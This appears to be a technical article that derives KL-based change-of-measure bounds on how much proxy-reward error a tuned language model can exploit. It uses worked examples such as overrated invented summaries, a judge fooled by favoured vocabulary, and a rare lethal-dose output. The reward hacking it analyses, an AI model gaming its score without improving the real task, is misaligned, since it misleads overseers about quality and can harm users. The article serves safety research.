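# Change-of-measure bounds on the proxy error a KL-limited policy can exploit

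## Proxy error, the reference policy and KL divergence

A change-of-measure bound limits how far the average of a quantity can move when one probability distribution replaces another. In AI safety, the two distributions are a language model before and after tuning, and the quantity is the error in the score used for tuning. Developers often keep the tuned model statistically close to the original, hoping that the score's errors will then do little harm. Given the distance between the models and how the score's errors are distributed over the original model's outputs, the bound caps the average error on the tuned model's outputs.

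### Tuning on a learned reward

The standard setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between alternative responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single number. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more common.

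The reward model usually learns from comparisons alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference d between their rewards and equals 1/(1 + e^−d). People prefer the higher-reward response 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1, and 88 percent when it is 2.

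A language model under training is a policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, given a prompt. Write π₀ for the reference policy, the model before this optimization, and π for the tuned policy that comes out of it. The usual training objective is

average reward under π − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is a measure of how far π has moved from π₀ and β sets the price of moving. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalty to tune a version of GPT-2 on human judgments. One of their stated reasons was to stop the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid", r being their learned reward. They also found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hit a chosen KL, in one case 8 nats (the unit comes below). That practice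 amounts to a KL budget, a ceiling on how far the tuned policy may go, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, writes the whole problem that way: maximize reward subject to a KL of at most some fixed amount.

The penalty would matter much less if the learned reward were accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that the learned reward always has some error, with causes that include limited data and human bias. Early experiments show how noisy the human judgments used to train it can be. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four responses, they agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another. Their summarization models learned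 mostly to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Replacing human labelers with an AI judge or an automatic checker introduces different errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a reward built from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots. Automatic checkers for mathematics and code are more objective but narrow. For example, one that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a fabricated derivation whose answer is correct.

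### Proxy error and excess error

The true reward, r, is the value that developers actually care about, and the proxy reward, r̂, is the score they optimize. The proxy error of an output is the difference

e = r̂ − r,

so a positive e means that the proxy overrates the output. (Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both write the gap the other way round, as true minus proxy.)

Take a single prompt that asks for a summary of an article, and suppose that the model has only four possible responses.

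| Output | π₀ | True reward r | Proxy reward r̂ | Error e | π | w = π/π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and clear | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B: accurate but terse | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| C: accurate but padded | 0.15 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| D: long, confident, partly invented | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 4.00 |

This proxy rewards length and confidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its scores imply that people would choose D over A 73 percent of the time, whereas the true rewards imply 12 percent.

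Under the reference policy, the average true reward and the average proxy reward are both 1.75, so the average error is zero. A developer who sampled responses from the original model and checked their scores would find no overall bias. Under the tuned policy in the table, the average proxy reward rises to 2.10, while the average true reward falls to 1.30.

The excess error is the average proxy error under the tuned policy minus its average under the reference. Here it is 0.80 − 0 = 0.80, made up of a proxy gain of 0.35 and a true loss of 0.45. Rearranging the definition gives the reason for wanting a bound on it:

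true gain = proxy gain − excess error.

The proxy gain is easy to measure because the reward model can score any output. An upper bound on the excess error therefore gives a lower bound on the true gain.

A policy "exploits" proxy error when it raises the average error by shifting probability toward outputs that the proxy overrates. The term does not imply that the model intends this or that true quality falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that adopted vocabulary that an automated judge favored. The prompt raised the pass rate for the system's stated rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

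Subtracting the reference average matters because the level of a learned reward is arbitrary. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. This shift raises e everywhere by 5 but does not change the excess error. Subtracting the average does not correct for differences in scale, so e is meaningful only if r̂ and r are in the same units.

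### The likelihood ratio and KL divergence

The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio, w = π/π₀, which is how many times as likely an output is under the tuned policy as under the reference. Tuning has made the invented summary D four times as likely and the terse one a third as likely. The average of w, weighted by the reference probabilities, is always 1 because extra probability on one output has to come from others.

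KL divergence, K for short, is the average of log w under the tuned policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. For the four outputs,

K = 0.40 log 0.80 + 0.10 log 0.33 + 0.30 log 2 + 0.20 log 4
= −0.089 − 0.110 + 0.208 + 0.277 = 0.286 nats.

K is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. A policy that always answered with D would have w = 20 on every response, so its KL would be log 20, or 3.0 nats. K is an average over the tuned policy's outputs, so it is most sensitive to outputs that the tuned policy favors and the reference seldom produced. Averaging log(π₀/π) under the reference instead gives a different number, 0.268 here, which the bounds do not use. If the tuned policy could produce an output to which the reference gave zero probability, K would be infinite. Language models normally avoid this, Wahi notes, because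 their final layer assigns some positive probability to every permitted sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

A real model has too many possible responses to list, but K is still easy to estimate. Lambert describes how to do it by sampling responses from the tuned model, computing the log-probability that each model gives them, and averaging the difference. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small changes per token can add up to a large K over a long response. Responses in Ziegler and colleagues' 8-nat runs were 24 tokens long, so K averaged a third of a nat per token. A K of 8 nats means that responses sampled from the tuned model were, in geometric average, about 3,000 times as likely under it as under the original. With many prompts, K is also averaged over prompts.

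K measures how far a policy is from the reference, but not in which direction. Suppose that tuning had instead produced the probabilities 0.86, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 for A to D. That policy has K = 0.289, almost the same as before, yet its excess error is −0.02 and its true reward rises from 1.75 to 1.94. Wahi gives a starker example, with three equally likely outputs of which the proxy overrates one by 1. A policy 0.280 nats from the reference lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, because it shifts probability toward an output that the proxy does not overrate. Another policy, only 0.013 nats away, raises the error to 0.40. K alone therefore cannot determine the excess error and can at most give an upper bound on it.

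Developers do not always measure K from the model at the start of training. Lambert says the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty during a long training run on reasoning tasks but periodically resets the reference to a recent snapshot. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring KL from whichever recent checkpoint generated the training data, because the data for training AI agents often come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. A small KL from a recent checkpoint does not guarantee a small KL from the original. KL obeys no triangle inequality, so even the sum of the KLs between successive checkpoints does not bound the total. Any bound is therefore relative to the reference used to measure K, and the error statistics must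 come from that same reference.

Some researchers working on reasoning models have argued for dropping the KL penalty. Developers can still measure the divergence K between a model trained without it and the reference policy, and the bounds apply to that measured K as they would to a budget set in advance.

### The errors of the reference policy

The other ingredient is the distribution of e when the outputs come from π₀. Write E₀ for an average under the reference. In the example E₀e = 0, and the variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is

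0.50 · 0² + 0.30 · (−1)² + 0.15 · 1² + 0.05 · 3² = 0.90.

Output D, which makes up one response in twenty, contributes half of it. The third moment, the average of the cubed error, is 1.2. It is positive because the largest errors are overestimates, which a policy can exploit.

Each moment gives one fact about the errors. The log-moment generating function, or log-MGF, packs all of them into a single curve:

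ψ(λ) = log E₀[exp(λ(e − E₀e))], for λ ≥ 0.

The cumulant generating function of the centred proxy error is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(e − m)) over the reference policy's outputs, where e is an output's error and m is the mean error. An output with probability p contributes p · exp(λ(e − m)) to that average. When λ is positive, large positive errors therefore get far more weight than their probability alone would give them, and a larger λ increases that weight.

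| λ | A | B | C | D | Sum | ψ(λ) | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.11 | 20.17 | 21.82 | 3.08 | 92% |

At λ = 0 every output counts according to its probability. The rare bad summary accounts for half the sum at λ = 1 and nearly all of it at λ = 2. Near λ = 0 the curve depends mainly on the variance, 0.90, and ψ(λ) is close to 0.90λ²/2. At λ = 0.1 this approximation gives 0.0045, and the true value is 0.0047. The approximation fails as λ grows, and at λ = 1 it gives 0.45 when the true value is 0.70. For large λ the curve approaches the straight line 3λ − 3.0, where the slope is the largest error and the constant is the logarithm of that error's probability, log 0.05.

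An output's term p · exp(λe) reaches 1 when λe = log(1/p), the point at which its error offsets its rarity. For D, this happens at λ = 1. For an output with the same error that appeared once in a million responses, it would happen at λ = 4.6. A sample of a few thousand responses would probably miss that output, yet it dominates ψ at high λ.

### The worst policy within the budget

Suppose a developer knows K, or has fixed a budget for it, and knows the distribution of e under the reference policy. What is the largest excess error that any policy within the budget can have?

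The worst case matters because training pushes probability toward outputs with high proxy scores, and an output can score highly either because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Liu and colleagues add that a tuned policy may favor outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, so accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule out large errors on those outputs. A bound that holds for every policy within the KL budget requires no assumption about which policy training will produce. It is pessimistic by design because, as Wahi notes, maximizing the proxy reward is generally not the same as maximizing the gap between the proxy and true rewards.

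Among all policies over the four summaries whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.286 nats, the worst has an excess error of about 0.84. The tuned policy in the table, at 0.80, is therefore close to the worst possible at its distance from the reference. In general, an inequality that combines K with ψ bounds the excess error. PAC-Bayes bounds in learning theory use the same inequality. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) covers these bounds, in which the reference is a prior distribution over hypotheses, fixed before the data arrive, and KL measures how far the learner has moved from it.

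## The change-of-measure inequality and what it guarantees

The inequality that links K, ψ and the excess error comes from two formulas about a pair of distributions. Let g be any function of the output for which E₀[exp(g)] is finite, and write E_π for an average under the tuned policy. The Gibbs variational formula is

log E₀[exp(g)] = the largest value, over all policies π, of E_π[g] − KL(π‖π₀),

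and the Donsker–Varadhan formula is

KL(π‖π₀) = the largest value, over all functions g, of E_π[g] − log E₀[exp(g)].

(Strictly, each "largest value" is a supremum, which a formula may approach without reaching.) In the Gibbs formula the function is fixed and the search runs over policies. In the Donsker–Varadhan formula the policies are fixed and the search runs over functions. Without the search, both leave the same inequality, which holds for every π and every g:

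E_π[g] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log E₀[exp(g)].

Rodríguez Gálvez's *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma* derives the Donsker–Varadhan formula from the Gibbs formula, which goes back to J. W. Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics. Gibbs showed that the average log-probability of a system's states plus their average energy divided by temperature is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Donsker and Varadhan (1975) proved their formula in *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time*, while studying the long-run behavior of random processes. They wrote it with a positive, bounded function u where later authors write exp(g). Alquier credits Solomon Kullback with the case of finitely many outcomes, which is enough for the four summaries.

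### The bound in three lines

Let π_λ be the reference policy reweighted by exp(λe) and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1:

π_λ = π₀ · exp(λe) / E₀[exp(λe)].

KL divergence is never negative, so for any tuned policy π and any λ above 0,

0 ≤ KL(π‖π_λ)

= K − λ E_π[e] + log E₀[exp(λe)]

= K − λ · (excess error) + ψ(λ).

The second line comes from writing out log(π/π_λ) and averaging it under π. The third uses the fact that log E₀[exp(λe)] equals λE₀e + ψ(λ), so the reference's average error moves into the excess error. Rearranging gives

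excess error ≤ (K + ψ(λ)) / λ.

Only the first step in the argument is an inequality, so the right-hand side exceeds the true excess error by exactly KL(π‖π_λ)/λ. This slack is zero only when the tuned policy is π_λ itself, which favors overrated outputs in this exponential proportion. *TeamTR* (2026), which tunes several cooperating language-model agents, uses the same decomposition to prove its own version of the bound.

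For the tuned policy in the four-summary example, K is 0.286 and the excess error is 0.80. At λ = 1, ψ is 0.704, so the bound is 0.990. The reweighted policy π₁ gives the four summaries probabilities of 0.247, 0.055, 0.202 and 0.497. The KL divergence of the tuned policy from π₁ is 0.190, which equals the gap between the bound and the excess error.

The KL inequality is weaker without the logarithm. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) lists a version with E₀[exp(g)] − 1 in place of log E₀[exp(g)]. This version results from dropping the requirement that the competing distributions sum to 1. In the example, it gives a bound of 1.31 at λ = 1.

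### Choosing λ

No one has to train π_λ. It is a device for the proof, and the proof works for every positive λ, so a developer may use whichever value gives the smallest bound. For the same tuned policy:

| λ | K/λ | ψ(λ)/λ | Bound | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 0.05 | 2.91 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
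| 1 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.54 | 1.68 | 0.88 |

K enters the bound multiplied by 1/λ, so a small λ makes the KL term large. A large λ shrinks that term but gives heavy weight to the reference's worst errors, and the bound climbs toward 3, the largest error of any summary. The best λ here is about 0.61. A larger K would favor a larger λ.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same approach to bound the gain in true reward instead of the error. It models the true rewards of the responses as independent Gaussians with variance σ², so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing over t gives a bound that grows as the square root of K.

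A poor choice of λ loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. In learning theory, Alquier similarly distinguishes methods where λ appears only in the bound from methods where it also affects how the method behaves, in which case a bad choice seriously hurts performance. His PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability over a random sample for a λ fixed beforehand, so λ may not depend on the data. The inequality here involves no sample, so a developer who knows ψ exactly can measure K first and then choose λ, but estimating ψ from samples brings the restriction back.

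### A floor under the true gain

The true gain equals the proxy gain minus the excess error, so

true gain ≥ proxy gain − (K + ψ(λ)) / λ.

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured before anyone scores the tuned policy's outputs for true quality. If the right-hand side is positive, the tuned policy is guaranteed to be an improvement.

With the reward model from the original table, the inequality does not guarantee that the true reward improves. The proxy gain is 0.35 and the bound on the proxy error is 0.84, so the true gain is at least −0.49. The actual gain was −0.45. Applying the inequality to −r, the negative of the true reward, gives the same lower bound without using the proxy, so the rise in the proxy score adds almost no information.

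The tuned policy with probabilities 0.86, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 improves the true reward by 0.19. If the developer repairs the reward model so that every error shrinks tenfold, the proxy rewards become 2, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.3. The bound also shrinks tenfold, because dividing e by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten inside ψ.

| Reward model | Tuned policy | K | Proxy gain | Bound | Certified floor | True gain |
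|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.35 | 0.84 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Original | 0.86, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.289 | 0.17 | 0.84 | −0.67 | 0.19 |
| Repaired | 0.86, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.289 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The two lower rows describe the same model, with the same KL and the same quality, and differ only in the reward model's errors. A failed certificate is therefore not evidence of harm.

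No tuned policy could pass with the original reward model, whatever its KL. The largest proxy gain a policy can achieve with a KL of K nats is given by the same formula as the largest excess error, with the log-MGF of the proxy reward in place of ψ. Over these four summaries, the proxy's log-MGF lies below the error's at every positive λ, so the largest possible excess error always exceeds the largest possible gain. A developer can make this comparison on the reference policy before any training.

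*Beyond Imitation* (2025), which recovers rewards from demonstrations, gives a simpler bound. The true gain is at least the proxy gain minus 2H times the largest absolute error, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For a single response scored by the original reward model, H = 1 and the largest absolute error is 3, so the bound subtracts 6 from the proxy gain. It needs neither ψ nor K, but it does not tighten when the policy stays close to the reference.

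Mroueh works out a ceiling to go with the floor. It applies to a policy that exactly maximizes proxy reward minus KL/λ, and it equals the proxy gain minus

(1/λ) log E*[exp(λ(e − E₀e))],

where E* is an average under a policy tuned in the same way on the true reward. Mroueh offers the subtracted term as an explanation of why true reward falls behind when a proxy overestimates it. The ceiling can be very loose. For the four summaries at λ = 1 it is 0.24, while the true reward of the exactly tuned policy falls by 0.22.

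### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation is a theorem, so a certificate that turns out to be wrong must rest on a wrong input.

The bound depends on K, the KL divergence between the tuned and reference policies. Overestimating K leaves the bound valid but looser. An underestimate of one nat makes the bound too low by 1/λ at a given λ. The certificate for the repaired reward model would still hold if the true K were as high as about 1.19 nats, four times the measured value. The more common mistake is to limit some other quantity and call it KL. Wahi points out that limiting edits to a system prompt does not limit the divergence of the outputs, since a one-line instruction can change behavior substantially. For an agent, K has to cover the whole sequence of actions. Kwa and colleagues compare the two policies on the states that the tuned policy reaches, and a developer who averages those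 divergences over steps must multiply by the number of steps to get K for the episode.

The second input is ψ, which must be finite for at least one positive λ. Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty does not protect against errors with heavy enough tails. The developer also has to know ψ, or an upper limit on it, and that requires true rewards for the reference policy's outputs. Wahi calls true reward "an idealization", and in practice developers rely on imperfect measures such as expert review or independently written tests. If reviewers never check a summary's sources, an invented source does not count as an error, and the certificate covers only the quality they checked.

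The bound limits how much error tuning adds, but it does not limit the reference policy's average error. That average error cancels when the two models are compared, so a certificate of improvement does not depend on it. It does matter to someone who reads the tuned model's score as a measure of its quality. A tuned model that improves on an unacceptable reference may still be unacceptable.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a harder objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which is that the reference for a language model is usually a predictor of trusted behavior, such as human writing, rather than the behavior itself. They prove that when the predictor is Bayesian, a KL limit measured from it no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. They also tuned a language model and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice, although they think present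 systems are too weak to show the failure precisely. The inequality still holds, because it applies to any reference, but a policy close to the predictor may not be close to the people it predicts.

Developers must also fix the error function before they measure its tails. The bound holds for all policies at once, so the tuned policy may depend on anything, including the measurements, but the reward model must not depend on them. If a developer measures the errors of a thousand candidate reward models on one sample and keeps the one that looks best, its measured errors tend to be smaller than its real ones. Alquier's introduction gives the size of this effect for average losses between 0 and 1. With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the true loss of a predictor chosen in advance is at most 0.039 above its measured loss. For the best of a thousand predictors, chosen after measuring,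 the margin is 0.070. A log-MGF is harder to estimate than an average loss because rare errors dominate it.

A related mistake is to keep the old ψ after patching a reward model that the policy has exploited. The patch changes e, so the developer has to measure the tails of e again.

### A small average and a rare disaster

The remaining assumption is that an average is the right thing to bound. Suppose the article is about a medicine, and the model can also write a fifth summary, E, which reads well but gives a lethal dose. The reference policy writes E once in a million responses. The tuned policy writes it once in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the policy that passed under the repaired reward model. That reward model does not detect the lethal dose and gives E a score of 2, the same as the best summary.

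The change barely affects the quantities a developer would monitor. K rises from 0.289 to 0.295, and the proxy gain stays at 0.19. Whether the tuned policy still counts as an improvement depends on the value someone assigns to E's true reward.

| True reward of E | Error on E | True gain | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| −12 | 14 | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| −188 | 190 | 0.00 | −5.8 |
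| −10,000 | 10,002 | −9.8 | −314 |

If reviewers rate summaries on a scale that stops at 0, a lethal summary scores the same as a partly invented one. By that scale, the certificate correctly passes a model that gives a fatal dose in one response out of a thousand. The certificate fails once the error on E is between 5 and 6, but the average does not turn negative until E is about 190 points worse than a good summary. A partly invented summary is 2 points worse, so one lethal dose would have to be as bad as about 95 of them. Most people would say it is far worse, and a true reward that scored it that way would give the right verdict.

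Rewards fitted to human comparisons are unlikely to match the true utilities of catastrophic outputs. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much is at stake. A difference of 14 means that people prefer the good summary to E with odds of about 1.2 million to one, and no feasible number of comparisons could distinguish that from a difference of 190. So someone has to set the scale for catastrophic outputs by judgment, and Cohen and colleagues warn that a reward that departs from true utility "even only rarely" can lead to very bad outcomes.

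Alternatively, a developer can bound the chance of a disaster directly and leave its badness out of the calculation. The inequality allows this because e can be any function, including one that equals 1 on lethal summaries and 0 on everything else. Its average is then a probability. With the best λ, the inequality implies that raising the probability of an event from p to q takes a KL divergence of at least

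q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For p of one in a million, the limits are weak:

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible chance of E |
|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.0059 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.286 | 3 in 100 |
| 1 | 10 in 100 |
| 8 | 63 in 100 |

The last row uses 8 nats, the level Ziegler and colleagues targeted in one of their experiments. Keeping E from growing more than tenfold would require a KL limit of about 0.00001 nats, far too small for any useful tuning.

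These are worst cases, in which the policy uses its whole KL budget to make E more likely. Exact optimization of the repaired reward model would not do this. E and the best summary have the same score, so their probabilities would rise by the same factor, which can never exceed 2 because the best summary starts at 0.50. A thousandfold rise would need another cause, such as training that generalized badly or a reward model that scored E above the best summary, and a KL limit alone rules out neither. A cap on the likelihood ratio would work better here, because if no response becomes more than four times as likely, the probability of E stays below four in a million.

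## Bounded and sub-Gaussian error: the square root of KL

The bound (K + ψ(λ))/λ uses the whole curve ψ, which a developer seldom knows. One number can replace the curve if the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that some constant σ² satisfies

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ ≥ 0.

The two sides are equal for a Gaussian error with variance σ², so under this condition the tail of large overestimates is no heavier than a Gaussian's. Statisticians often call the variance factor σ² the "proxy variance", a name unrelated to the proxy reward.

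Putting the condition into the inequality gives

excess error ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

As λ grows, K/λ falls and λσ²/2 rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at λ = √(2K)/σ, and there

excess error ≤ σ√(2K).

A KL of half a nat therefore allows at most σ of excess error, and 8 nats allow at most 4σ. Halving the bound requires cutting the KL to a quarter. The formula also holds when K is the average KL over prompts. Mroueh proves this by applying the same λ to every prompt, averaging, and only then minimizing over λ, with a σ² that is valid for the errors on every prompt.

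### Errors in a known range

The easiest way to get a variance factor is to know the range of the errors. If every error lies between a and b, Hoeffding's lemma states that

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8,

so (b − a)²/4 is a valid variance factor. The proof looks at the curvature of ψ. Both ψ and its slope are zero at λ = 0, and its second derivative at λ is the variance of e under the reweighted policy π_λ. Whatever the policy, a quantity confined to an interval of width b − a has a variance of at most (b − a)²/4, which it reaches when half the probability sits at each end. Integrating that limit twice gives the lemma, and therefore

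excess error ≤ (b − a)√(K/2).

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(K/2), leads to the same formula. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of outputs. The excess error is at most (b − a) · TV, because moving probability from one output to another raises the mean error by at most b − a per unit of probability moved. A developer who can measure TV directly gets a tighter bound by using it instead of K. In the running example, tuning added 0.15 to the probability of C and 0.15 to that of D, so TV is 0.30. With errors from −1 to 3, this gives a bound of 1.20 on the excess error, compared with 1.51 from K = 0.286.

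The range formula soon stops being informative. Take errors in [−1, 1] with a reference average of 0. No policy can have an excess error above 1, yet the formula gives √(2K), which passes 1 at K = 0.5. At the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted, it gives 4. For a general range, the formula becomes vacuous once K reaches

2 · ((b − E₀e)/(b − a))²,

and this is never more than 2 nats. Above that budget, knowing the range of the errors and nothing else gives no protection beyond the range itself.

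More knowledge of the distribution helps. Kearns and Saul showed in 1998, as Marchal and Arbel (2017) recount in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*, that for errors in [0, 1] with mean μ the variance factor can be lowered from 1/4 to

(1 − 2μ) / (2 log((1 − μ)/μ)).

For the four summaries, this lowers the factor from 4 to 3.64 after rescaling to their range of 4. The smallest factor that satisfies the definition is 1.56.

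| Basis for σ² | σ² | σ√(2K) at K = 0.286 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the errors | 4 | 1.51 |
| Range and mean | 3.64 | 1.44 |
| Smallest valid factor | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| Variance of the errors | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The last row is wrong because it uses the variance as the variance factor, which gives a "bound" that an actual policy exceeds. The tuned policy in the example has an excess error of 0.80, and the worst policy at that KL has 0.84.

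### A ceiling for every algorithm

Mroueh presents σ√(2K) as a transportation inequality, a bound on how far an average can shift between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, any tuned policy gains at most σ√(2K), where σ² now describes the reward. Experiments had already shown gains growing like √K, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n (drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score). Mroueh argues that no algorithm can exceed this bound, which can be raised only by changing the reference model so that its rewards have a fatter tail. A later version, written with Apoorva Nitsure, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

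If σ² is a valid sub-Gaussian factor for the errors, no training method can produce more than σ√(2K) of excess error within a KL budget of K. This condition is also necessary. A textbook lemma that Mroueh quotes shows that if every policy obeys the bound, then the errors are sub-Gaussian with factor σ². So if a developer's σ² is too small, some policy breaks the bound.

Errors with somewhat heavier tails have a weaker ceiling. Mroueh's sub-gamma condition is

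ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ² / (2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c,

where c is a scale for the tail. An exponentially distributed error with mean c satisfies it with σ = c. Minimizing over λ gives λ = √(2K)/(σ + c√(2K)) and

excess error ≤ σ√(2K) + cK.

The extra term is small at low K but eventually becomes the larger of the two. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the two terms are equal at 8 nats, where the bound is 8 instead of the sub-Gaussian 4. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the broader family of sub-Weibull distributions, whose tails fall roughly like exp(−x^θ). Sub-Gaussian errors have θ = 2 and exponential ones θ = 1. When θ is below 1, methods based on the log-MGF fail.

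Mroueh also shows that the ceiling can be lower if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the tuned policy too. One form of the result replaces K with the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), and the reference's variance factor with the tuned policy's. For the errors of the four summaries, it gives a ceiling of 0.91 instead of 0.95. This is of little use for certifying a policy, because finding the tails of the error under the tuned policy requires true rewards for its outputs, and someone who has those can measure the excess error directly.

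Aouad and colleagues add a limit that comes from the training data for the reward model. In their model, with independent Gaussian true rewards, a policy tuned on M human comparisons has a true gain of at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7, so KL beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the ceiling on true gain. Since the proxy gain is the true gain plus the excess error, any proxy gain above that ceiling must be excess error. Here the mathematics gives a minimum for the error instead of a maximum.

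### A proxy that is never off by more than ε

Suppose that the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every possible output. The errors then lie in [−ε, ε], an interval of width 2ε, and the excess error is at most 2ε · TV. Mroueh works this out for best-of-n, whose total variation distance from the reference is at most

n^(−1/(n−1)) · (1 − 1/n).

His theorem bounds the true gain from above by the sub-Gaussian upper bound on the proxy gain plus an error term, 2ε times this quantity. The same step shows that the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus the error term. The table compares this term with the range formula's value when best-of-n has its largest possible KL.

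| n | Largest TV | Excess error, from TV | Excess error, from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50ε | 0.62ε |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.94ε | 1.13ε |
| 16 | 0.78 | 1.56ε | 1.92ε |
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.89ε | 2.69ε |

The TV bound never exceeds 2ε, however large n is, but the proxy gain can keep growing, like √(log n) if the upper tail of the scores is at least as heavy as a Gaussian's. Once n is large enough, the guaranteed true gain is then positive and rising. Mroueh connects this to experiments in which best-of-n degraded less as the reward model approached the true reward.

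The assumption is strong, though, because ε has to bound the error even on outputs that nobody has ever sampled. If a single summary contains a lethal dose, and the proxy scores it 2 when its true reward is −10,000, then ε must be at least 10,002.

### Why the variance is not the variance factor

The mistake was mild in the four-summary table, but it is much worse when errors are rare. Suppose the error is 1 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise, so the proxy badly overrates one response in ten thousand. The variance is 0.0001, and with that as σ², the formula gives an excess error of at most 0.014 at K = 1. A policy with a KL of 1 nat can reach about 0.155, eleven times as much.

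Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, give the reason. The smallest valid variance factor is the maximum over λ of

2ψ(λ)/λ²,

and the variance is only the value of this expression at λ = 0. For the rare error it behaves as follows.

| λ | 2ψ(λ)/λ² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.00014 |
| 5 | 0.0011 |
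| 10 | 0.023 |
| 18.4 | 0.054 |
| 30 | 0.046 |

The rare error contributes little to the expression until exp(λ) is large enough to offset its rarity. The expression peaks at 0.054, more than 500 times the variance. Marchal and Arbel's formula for errors in [0, 1] gives the same value because it is exact for an error that is always 0 or 1. At K = 1 the corrected bound is 0.33, while Hoeffding's lemma gives 0.71. Even with the best variance factor, the bound here is twice the error a policy can reach, because the factor is the expression's peak value but is applied at every λ.

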